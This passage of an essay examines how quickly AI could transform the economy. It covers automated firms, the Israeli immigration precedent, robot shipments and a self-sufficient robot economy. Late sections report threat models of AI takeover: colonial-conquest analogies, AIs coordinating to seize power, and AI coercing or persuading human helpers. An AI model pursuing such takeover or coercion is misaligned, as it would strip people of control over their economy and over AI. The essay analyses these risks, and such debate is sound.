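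Patel's position is thus closer to the slow view than his conclusions suggest. Reading a firm's files in minutes would not help an AI much with unwritten rules, which are much of the reason reorganisation is expensive. His AI worker would have to learn them as a new employee does, by doing the work and being corrected. Both sides agree that unwritten knowledge is a serious obstacle today. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep dealing with it at their own pace, while Patel expects a future AI to deal with it by itself.

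### A firm made of copies

Patel's earlier *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes what might follow. He was only 25% sure that it was roughly right about how firms of AGIs would work. He thought most people were picturing a very clever assistant for everyone and overlooking what AIs could do as a group.

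Copying is the simplest of these group advantages. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could make thousands of copies and spread the cost of training across them. If the training cost $10 million, 10,000 copies would bring it down to $1,000 each, so it would make sense to give every copy expertise that no employer could afford to give a person. A company could also copy a whole team that worked well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once.

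Management would change even more. In Patel's example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, so he depends on 30,000 middle managers and on reports that leave out most of the detail. An AI chief executive could fill all those management posts with copies of itself, which could review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. Patel expects this to end the usual conflict between a company's interests and those of its employees. He admits that it would worsen the conflict between managers and shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

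The copies would also merge what they learned. Each would do a different job, and a central model would absorb the results through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or changes to the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves. People can pass on what they know only by teaching it, which can take years. Of all Patel's proposals, this one depends most on the ability he considers missing, which is learning from work. Any firm can already run a thousand copies of a model, but without that ability the copies have little to merge.

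Finally, a whole firm could be copied. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy its staff, routines and know-how together. This would speed up economic change more than the rest, because a firm would pay for complementary investment only once. During electrification, every factory owner had to work out a new layout for his own building. An AI firm that had worked out how to settle insurance claims could open in another country with the same know-how on its first day, although it would still have to adapt to local law.

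Patel doesn't think one giant company would necessarily take over the economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organising some things internally is cheaper than buying them on the market each time. Cheap and accurate communication between copies of an AI would therefore make firms larger. But a company that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers want, and it learns this through profits and losses. Good decisions would also require spending on computing, and Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive alone.

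### When 710,000 people came to Israel

Economists have measured how an economy absorbs a sudden inflow of skilled people, which provides some evidence relevant to the immigrant comparison. At the end of 1989 the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration. *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* (Cohen and Hsieh, 2000) reports that more than 710,000 people had moved to Israel by 1997, which increased its working-age population by over 15%. More than 330,000 of them came in 1990 and 1991. *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (Friedberg, 1997) reports that the inflow added 4% to Israel's population in 1990 alone. By comparison, immigration to the United States added about 1% a year to its population at its peak in the early twentieth century.

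The newcomers were unusually skilled. About 60% had been to college, compared with 30–40% of native Israelis. Those who arrived between 1990 and 1993 included 57,000 engineers, in a country that had only 30,000 in 1989. Cohen and Hsieh followed what happened to the immigrants as a group:

| Immigrants from the former Soviet Union | 1990 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Men working or looking for work | 32% | Almost the same share as native Israelis by 1992 |
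| Women working or looking for work | 19% | Almost the same share as native Israelis by 1992 |
| Unemployment among men in the labour force | 41% | 7% in 1995 |
| Unemployment among women in the labour force | 53% | 12% in 1995 |
| Employed immigrants in manufacturing, construction or unskilled manual jobs | 54% | 41% in 1997 |

These averages include new arrivals, so they understate how well the early immigrants were doing by the later dates. Even so, "immediately" is too strong. Immigrants took about two years to join the labour market, and unemployment took about five to come down. The state helped by giving unemployed immigrants monthly payments and rent subsidies. Both changes were still far quicker than the spread of electric motors through American factories.

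Using the immigrants' skills took much longer. Most employed immigrants started in kinds of manufacturing, building and unskilled jobs that only about a quarter of native Jewish workers held. In 1994, immigrants' occupations in the Soviet Union were a very poor guide to their occupations in Israel. Friedberg notes that many lacked the language skills for their professions. The immigrants moved into better jobs over time, and between 1992 and 1997 their real hourly wages grew by 4.2% a year for men and 5.9% for women. But an engineer who spent several years on a building site had integrated into the economy while making little use of engineering skills.

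Cohen and Hsieh estimate that native Israelis' average effective wages fell by 20% at the height of the inflow and were back at their earlier level by 1997. They argue that wages fell because more workers had to share the same machines and buildings. This made new ones more profitable, so firms invested heavily, mostly with money borrowed abroad, and wages rose again. Other causes probably contributed to the fall. In a textbook model in which capital earns a third of income, 8% more workers with the same capital would lower wages by only about 2.5%. Friedberg also points out that a Palestinian uprising and the Gulf War affected the economy in the same years.

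Friedberg found no harm to native workers. Wages grew more slowly in occupations that more immigrants entered, but immigrants may have ended up in those occupations because conditions there were already poor. When she used the immigrants' occupations in the former Soviet Union to predict which ones they would enter in Israel, the adverse effect disappeared. Goldner and Paserman, in *Mass Migration to Israel and Natives' Employment Transitions*, made a similar correction and found that the apparent effect on men's job losses shrank substantially. These findings are consistent with Cohen and Hsieh's, because comparing occupations can't reveal a fall in wages common to all of them.

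The Israeli record supports the claim that a modern economy can find work for many capable newcomers within a few years. But the immigrants had some advantages that AI lacks. They could take manual jobs while they looked for something better, whereas AI without good robots could compete only for work done on a computer. They could sign a lease, open a bank account and start a company in their own names, which AI has no legal standing to do. They could also learn on the job, which Patel thinks AI cannot do. AI, in turn, already knows the language and needs no housing.

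The biggest difference is the number of workers. Israel's wages recovered because the inflow slowed while investment caught up. If Byrnes is right about how AGI would be manufactured, the inflow of AI workers would accelerate as long as each new one earned more than it cost, so human wages might not recover in the same way. An inflow of AI workers equal to the whole existing workforce would be proportionally about twelve times as large as the one Israel absorbed in 1990 and 1991. Israel could also pay for its investment boom with foreign loans, but the world as a whole can't borrow from abroad, so it would have to produce the extra chips, power stations and buildings itself, which takes time even when everybody wants them.

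### Why a new firm can move faster than an old one

New firms can speed up AI's effects even if the AI is less capable than Byrnes's AGI. People can found companies around existing AI, and if these companies charge much less or offer much better products, they can take customers from firms that are slow to change.

Eight Microsoft researchers make a version of this argument in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman et al., 2026). They divide the use of AI into three stages. First AI helps people with single tasks, then it takes over routine tasks within an unchanged process, and eventually firms rebuild the process around what AI does well. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they attribute the delay mainly to organisations, not the models. They think established firms have the money to rebuild but little incentive to disrupt a business that works, while new firms have the incentive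 but less money. An industry can stay at the second stage for a long time if nobody forces firms to rebuild. They expect rapid change once an entrant without old systems shows that a rebuilt process works.

An established firm may sensibly refuse to change and still lose. For example, a hypothetical insurer spends $100 on handling each claim. A process built around AI would cost $60 a claim to run, but to convert, the insurer would have to retrain its staff, move its old records and temporarily run two systems side by side. This would cost another $50 a claim, spread over all its future claims. Conversion would raise its total to $110, so it keeps its old process. A new insurer has nothing to convert and pays only $20 a claim to set up the same AI process, for a total of $80. If the new insurer charges $90 a claim, it makes $10, while the old insurer, which has to match the price, loses $10.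 Converting at that point would increase the old insurer's loss to $20.

This helps explain why McElheran and colleagues found that older American plants suffered most when they adopted AI. It also partly answers the question about the factory owners who kept their old buildings because they were still profitable, since that profit disappears once a competitor with a new building cuts prices far enough.

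How quickly new firms take over depends on how quickly they can grow. If they start with 1% of a market and their share doubles every year, they reach half in under six years. If their share grows by 20% a year, they need more than 21 years, about as slow as electrification.

Several things limit growth. Customers stay with firms they know, particularly when they can't judge the product in advance. With insurance, for example, they can't tell whether the insurer pays fairly until after an accident. Firms in regulated industries need licences, as Corgi did. Insurers and banks also need capital to cover losses before they can serve many customers, and they need more as they grow, however few people they employ. Rothschild and colleagues add that customers and firms will hesitate to delegate serious decisions to AI until they can inspect what it did and know who pays for its mistakes.

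A new firm also has to deal with other organizations' old systems. It can design its own work around AI, but its suppliers may still send invoices as scanned documents, and the hospital that treats its customers may answer questions only by telephone. New firms are therefore likely to enter fastest where they depend on few outside parties, as in software or online advertising. Trials of AI-run shops have begun to test whether an agent could run even a simple business without people.

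### Self-improving technology and slow users

In February 2026, an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah set off an argument about how quickly AI could displace workers. Fortune (2026) describes the essay as an imagined memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen by 38%. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) that the essay confused the speed of the technology with the speed of its use. It argued that AI's ability to improve itself does not imply that firms and people will adopt it at a self-accelerating pace.

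Citadel Securities gives several reasons to expect gradual adoption of AI. Adoption of a new technology normally follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up as costs fall and flattens when the remaining users have less to gain. Integration is expensive, and regulation follows. If AI were about to replace workers, one would expect a jump in the share of working-age adults who use it at work every day, but survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showed none.

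Its most interesting argument is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than people use now. That demand would push up the price of computing, and firms would keep human workers wherever an hour of AI work cost more than an hour of human work.

That would slow things down, but it's a less permanent limit than Citadel Securities suggests. A high price for computing is also a strong reason to build more of it, as Byrnes's experience curve implies. Byrnes guesses that running AGI would eventually cost well under $0.10 an hour. If he is roughly right, the limit lasts only until the supply of chips and electricity catches up, and the speed of the change depends heavily on how many years that takes. The S-curve doesn't settle the question of speed either, because a technology can follow one over a few years or over a century.

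The economist Eric Crampton accepted nearly all of this on his blog Offsetting Behaviour. But in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), he points out that slow institutions don't have to learn if faster ones replace them. (The economist Joseph Schumpeter described how new firms destroy old ones.) Surveys could then be misleading, because they count workers, not sales. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, and 50 of them are in new firms that use AI for everything and sell ten times as much per worker as the old firms. Only 5% of the industry's workers rely heavily on AI, but their firms make about a third of its sales.

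Crampton offers this as a possibility, and his evidence is thin. His main example is an individual who used Claude to make charts that he thought were better than anything from New Zealand's statistics agency. He also mentions that very productive and much less productive firms already coexist in the same industries, which counts against him because competition evidently doesn't remove the laggards quickly. He answers that a large enough gap might drive them out. That is reasonable, but new firms would then need an advantage well beyond the productivity gaps that already persist within industries.

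### What new firms look like so far

If new firms were about to displace old ones, we should see more of them, producing more with fewer people. Citadel Securities cites Census Bureau data showing a surge in applications to start American businesses. It uses the data to argue that AI need not cause a collapse in demand, but they also fit Crampton's argument. They are weak evidence for it, since an application shows only that someone intends to start a business. Many applicants never hire anybody, and the data don't show who uses AI.

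The evidence on the size of founding teams is better. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared new firms in areas with high and low exposure to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the high-exposure areas, the average executive team of a new firm shrank slightly after the release, from 2.03 people by 0.016, or about 0.8%, which is one fewer executive for every 62 new firms. Nearly all of the fall was among small firms, and the estimate for large ones was close to zero. The new firms also had fewer shareholders, and fewer of their founders had started a company before. AI thus seems to have made it a little easier for people without much money or experience to start a business.

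An effect of 0.8% is small compared with an insurer staffed by agents, but most of the AI involved was chatbots that answered questions, and the agents of late 2026 can do far more of the work. Revenue per employee would be a more direct test, because a firm can have fewer founders simply by being a smaller business, whereas displacement requires new firms to sell more per employee. The revenue figures in circulation come largely from start-ups and their investors, who have good reason to publicise exceptional cases.

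*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) also compared entrepreneurs before and after the release of ChatGPT. People working alone started more ventures, because AI let them try out new ideas that had previously needed a team. But teams used AI to improve their products, and they still produced the best ones. Displacement of established firms depends more on the most successful ventures than on how many are started, because most new businesses stay small or close. A thousand one-person companies pose little threat to an established insurer unless a few of them grow large enough to take its customers.

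## The case for a separate economy of AIs and robots

A company run by AI would still depend on people if it bought its electricity, chips and repairs from firms that employ them. Some researchers expect AI and robots to eventually run the mines, factories and power stations too, ending that dependence. They think this part of the economy will then grow faster than any human workforce could make it grow.

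### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026 because "artificial general intelligence" had become so vague that people were already applying it to existing chatbots. By her definition, AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems, with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

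The AIs would first have to keep the power on. Robots would maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centres, and replace whatever wore out. To multiply, the AIs could begin by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could compress themselves no further, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Other robots would have to build and repair all these robots. In the longer term, the AIs would also have to cope with exhausted mines, heat and pollution from their own industry, and solar storms that can damage power grids.

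Cotra's test depends on what people let AI do as well as on what it can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, AI would not be self-sufficient. She doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip designers are eager to automate and could buy up slower suppliers. That is plausible for chip design, but a new mine or power station needs permits whoever owns it, so buying the supplier would not remove the delay from permitting.

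In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the path into smaller steps. For any sector, she asks how much output would fall if all the people left, and how much it would fall if all the AI did. In farming today, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because no combine harvester runs a farm. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something by themselves, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. A hypothetical industry that makes 100 units a year with people and AI together might pass through these stages:

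| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

Chess has already reached the last stage. A computer with a human partner can still draw against another computer, but only if the human always plays the move their own computer chooses.

Cotra thinks AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants, will set the pace for other sectors. She would not be very surprised if AI research had already reached adequacy. This would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. At parity, she expects AI companies to have the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would soon develop AI that learns new skills from far less data. Such AI could learn mining, electrical engineering and the control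 of robots. She thinks self-sufficiency would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places, and most of the dispute is about this last step.

### From coached workers to robots that build robots

Even the fastest forecasts rely on human workers at first. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive bureaucratic rules and an AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building a factory. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month and use most of their capacity to build more capacity.

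Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, explained the reasoning to the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. Robots contain much the same materials and components as cars, so an AI company could buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. He compared this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The zones would need many machines that look nothing like people, including mining robots, driverless vehicles, construction machines and the machine tools used in factories.

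This partly explains why today's owners would give up profitable buildings. The factory owners of 1910 had no reason to, but a car maker would sell if an AI company offered more than the cars could earn. The coaching is harder to believe. An AI can tell a novice exactly where to weld, but his first few hundred welds will probably still be bad.

The scenario also assumes that the AI is far more capable than any person by 2028 and that the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in their notes that they imagine industry converting about five times as fast as it did in the war, but that they are very uncertain about this. Cotra's version requires somewhat less. She told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that AI better than the best experts at all computer work could use human labour to build its first robots, and that within perhaps a year or two those robots could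 be running the chip factories and gathering the raw materials.

### How fast robots and factories could double

Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly estimate how long a factory takes to produce its own weight, using Tesla's factory in Shanghai. It makes about 750,000 cars a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which is probably too much, it weighs about 600,000 tons and produces its own weight in under five months. But a car factory assembles parts from other factories, which use steel from other companies' smelters, and all of these plants would have to double as well.

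*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes the suppliers into account. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining used to make it. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy like this can grow if it makes all its own inputs. Binder adds robots and chips as two more products and removes human labour. With the 402 industries in the 2017 tables, he finds that output could double about once a year.

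Suppose $100 worth of mines, factories and robots can make another $100 worth in a year, after supplying its own materials and replacing what wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles every year. If people consume half of the new output, the stock grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them.

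Binder assumes no new technology and no AI beyond human level, which makes his estimate more cautious than the one in *AI 2027*. Several changes to his assumptions barely affect the result. Robots and chips are a small share of total output, so they could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly. Mining is also a small share, at about 1%. Allowing for the time it takes to build things lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Without fossil fuels, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

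Starting from today's economy would take longer, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. The prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might even hire more people.

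All this depends on robots that can do the work. The tables show how much steel goes into a machine tool, but not whether a robot could operate one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that did the work of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it matched a person for only eight hours a day, it would take about 18 weeks. If it broke down for good after a month, it would never earn back its price.

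Others think the economy could eventually double in much less than a year. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought call this an "industrial explosion" with three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories make more of themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources would set. They argue that feedback, in which each improvement speeds up the next, is more likely in physical industry than in software.

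Kokotajlo bases his upper bound on biology. Grass can double in a few weeks with sunlight and a little water, and algae can double in hours, so physics allows things to copy themselves that fast. Byrnes gives the similar example of a bacterium that lives on sunlight and can double in a day. But these organisms make only more of themselves, from simple ingredients. An economy that runs on computer chips has to copy some of the most complicated factories ever built, and nobody knows how to do that as quickly as grass grows. *AI 2027* describes much slower growth. Its economic growth accelerates about thirtyfold, which would shorten the doubling time from 20 years to roughly eight months.

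### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks these forecasts underestimate the difficulties of the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Lee's caution comes partly from a visit to George Mason University, where he saw small delivery robots from the company Starship bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profit margins held them back, and he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough in hardware.

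Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing, which is hard for people, is comparatively easy for a robot. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to collect training data on touch. She adds that other sensors might make up for this, as laser and radar sensors do for self-driving cars.

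The history of remote control is good evidence for Cotra's side. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Crude hands can therefore do skilled work if a good enough mind controls them. But remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so these examples don't show that such hands would be fast or cheap enough for ordinary work.

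Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, whereas a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If a million robots each needed ten hours of a technician's time a week, keeping them running would take about 260,000 full-time technicians. If they each needed ten hours a year, it would take 5,000. Better AI could help design longer-lasting motors, and robots could eventually repair one another, but engineers would still have to run the motors for a long time to find out how they fail.

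Lee also expects most factories to prefer simpler machines. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it can do most of a task if a person brings it a box of parts. Automation could then cover 95–99% of the work and leave people a small but essential share. Binder replies that workers freed from everything else could do the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But this works only if the workers are where the tasks are. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and crawl spaces and telephone poles are also scattered.

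Chip factories raise a different problem because they depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that AI might also become good enough at learning to rediscover any missing knowledge by trial and error.

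Her first answer seems right for the most valuable work. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Collier notes that American attempts to build chip factories lack trained people. Her answer is less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain, where automation would earn less. For those, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn an unfamiliar job, so her forecast depends on AI being able to learn at work, which Patel thinks current AI can't do.

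Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She can imagine a later stage with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Lee thinks AI would still need far more people than that, possibly tens of millions. But he accepts that AI could direct a whole society of willing people a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra cares about the number because an AI that needed only a few thousand helpers might find enough of them by coercion or persuasion. AI could therefore hold a great deal of power well before it was self-sufficient.

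She also thinks AI might skip most of these difficulties by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he expects it to take decades. There is little evidence either way, since the answer depends on how quickly an AI much smarter than people could make laboratory discoveries.

### Robots and driverless taxis in late 2026

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would change his mind, even if the robots had poor hands. He suggested that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. The number of humanoids is now rising rapidly. Manufacturers shipped a little over 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年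 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000.

Most of these robots are used outside factories and warehouses. More than 60% of the robots Counterpoint Research counted in the first half went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Only 13%, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing, and 5% went to logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count for the first half, about 19,100, but puts the share in industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two breakdowns may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that greet theme park visitors.

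The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 12 million a year, about 200 times the 60,000 that TechNode gives as the forecast for all of 2026. Shipments would reach that level in under four years if they quadrupled every year, roughly as they did in the year to mid-2026, and in nearly eight if they doubled every year. TechNode also gives a forecast of 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, it would take ten years. Lee's other tests were cost and repairability, and shipment figures don't measure how long a robot works before it breaks.

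Driverless taxis are further along and give some support to both sides. Alphabet's Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That would mean doubling roughly every six months, which fits Cotra's view that machines can spread quickly once their software works. But making the software reliable enough took many years, and the new cars are still only planned.

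People also remain part of the service, and the cars often drive without passengers. According to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026), Waymo provides more than half a million paid rides a week but needs remote operators for difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain the cars. Waymo provided a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of its miles carried no passenger.

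### Going it alone or trading

Even if AI could build a separate economy, it might do better by trading with people. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an early version of this question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might improve so fast that a single project would overtake the rest of the world, needing little that outsiders made. Hanson replied that every project depends on tools, parts and ideas from many others, so a project that traded its advances would usually grow faster than one that kept to itself. He argued that farming and industry had both sped up growth enormously without letting one small team outgrow everybody else.

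Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar objection in a 2025 interview with Patel. Besiroglu said that AI would gain more from using existing supply chains and markets than from setting up on an island somewhere. Erdil added that people confuse the smallest set of factories that could reproduce itself with the most efficient way to grow. Both still expect AI to cause explosive growth and eventually do most of the work in the economy, but they think this will happen within the existing economy.

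They also have a commercial interest in this view, because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel has invested in it. A company that sells automation would rather its customers saw AI as a new workforce than as a rival economy. Their argument about trade doesn't depend on their motives, though, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of it. In *AI 2027*, trade with the human economy makes the zones double in less than a year.

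The disagreement is about what happens later. Suppose a robot economy starts at 1% of the size of the human one and doubles every year, while the human economy grows by 3% a year. The two are about the same size after seven years, and after ten the robot economy is nearly eight times as large. If it always bought inputs worth half its output from people, those purchases would equal 0.5% of human production at the start, about half after seven years and almost four times the total after ten. Well before then, the robot economy would have to make most of its own inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect this, with robots opening new mines once human mines can't supply enough. A separate economy could therefore emerge from trade without anyone deciding to create one.

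Patel also raised with them Kokotajlo's argument that a newcomer can work within an economy and still take it over. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas relied on local labour to mine silver. The East India Company traded in India before ruling it, and had few British employees compared with the country's population. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same point about Hernán Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies.

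Erdil replied that being able to take over doesn't give AIs a reason to do it. The United States could invade Guatemala but has little to gain from it. If AIs already received nearly all income, seizing the rest would bring them little and would damage the rules they also rely on to deal with one another. He also doubted that all AIs would act together, any more than all young people do. Patel answered that many AIs would be copies of the same model, which would make it easier for them to cooperate. He added that divisions among the Spanish had not saved the Aztecs, since Cortés had to fight off a Spanish force sent to arrest him and still conquered them.

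Besiroglu argued that war is wasteful, so the two sides would have good reason to negotiate. Patel pointed out that people could also lose control through a settlement, if they were so outmatched that they accepted whatever they were offered. Besiroglu thought this would be much less worrying, because people might still become far richer.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the stronger argument about how a robot economy would begin. But their point about efficiency doesn't show that people would stay in control, and Erdil conceded that AIs could probably take over if they coordinated to do so. He is optimistic mainly because today's AIs don't behave as if they want to take over, but we can't infer from the efficiency of supply chains what future AIs will want.

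A government could also use a robot economy to overpower other countries. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, much as Yudkowsky imagined a single project doing. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. He also worries that a government that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them.

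### Who would buy the output

A common objection is that robots don't buy things, so if AI took people's jobs and wages, there might be nobody to buy what it made, and growth would stop. Readers of Byrnes's essay on economics and AI raised several forms of this objection, and his replies usefully explain what demand is.

One reader asked where the extra demand would come from, since buyers have to produce something before they can pay for anything. Byrnes answered with his comparison to a growing population, whose newcomers both produce and buy.

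The reader then pointed out that humans consume things for their own sake, and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes suggested imagining AIs that wanted films and cars just as people do, which would remove the difficulty. He then imagined them wanting ambitious projects instead, such as curing cancer or building quantum computers. Some people already spend their money this way. Jeff Bezos, for example, puts about $2 billion a year from his Amazon fortune into his rocket company, Blue Origin. Byrnes argued that the economy wouldn't collapse if everyone bought rockets instead of films.

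Another reader thought that it might. He argued that if every large listed company announced it was putting all its money into rockets, with no prospect of profit, banks and investors would revalue everything they owned, causing a crash. He also argued that whether spending counts as consumption or investment depends on the buyer's purpose, and that an AI that spent its owner's money on its own projects would be ignoring the owner's purpose.

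Byrnes replied that this was mostly a matter of accounting. On a slave-owner's farm, accountants would presumably treat the workers' food as a cost of growing wheat, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers were freed, the same food would count as consumption and measured output would jump, although nothing physical had changed. He thought we could similarly ask how many AIs there are and what they are building without deciding whether any of it is consumption.

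Byrnes is right about what is physically possible. Total spending includes investment and government purchases as well as consumption, so factories can sell robots to other factories, or weapons to an army, even if households buy nothing. Ely and Szentes model an extreme case, in which AI copies itself until human consumption falls to zero. But the second reader is right about an economy with human owners, who invest because they expect to sell something eventually and would stop if they saw no buyers ahead. A shortage of consumers could therefore end a boom funded by ordinary investors, but it would do little to restrain governments in an arms race or AIs with their own goals.

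People would keep wanting more goods for some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people who had lost their wages could buy these things only if they owned part of the robot economy, or if a government taxed it and gave them the money.

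## Whether AI is little used because adoption is slow or because abilities are missing

AI can already do a good deal of office work, yet most offices run much as they did before. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mostly to slow organisations, in which case better models will change little until firms catch up. Patel thinks the reason is that models lack abilities almost every job needs. If he is right, the economy could change soon after models gain those abilities, and today's slow adoption is a poor guide to how long that change will take.

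The best evidence comes from people who want to use AI and need nobody's permission. Suppose a bookkeeper who works alone gives an agent a client's year-end accounts. If the accounts come back with mistakes that take her a day to find, the agent lacks an ability she needs. If they come back correct but the client's finance director takes three weeks to read them, the client's organisation is limiting how much the agent helps.

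The two explanations also make different predictions about who gains first:

| | If organisations are the limit | If ability is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Gain early, because few people have to agree to a change | Gain little, because AI fails at the same tasks as in large firms |
| New firms | Need far fewer employees than older rivals | Need people for the same tasks as older rivals |
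| AI labs | Already hand most of their work to AI | Still need people, despite using AI heavily |

AI agents often fail because nobody has told them how a particular firm does things. This can count as slow adoption, since the firm could fix it by writing its rules down (a complementary investment), or as a missing ability, since a better agent could learn the rules on the job. In such cases it makes little sense to ask which of the two is to blame, but it still matters which fix comes first.

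### Many users and few hours

Measured by number of users, adoption has been very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of the population used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within three years of its mass-market release. Personal computers and the internet both took longer to reach that share.

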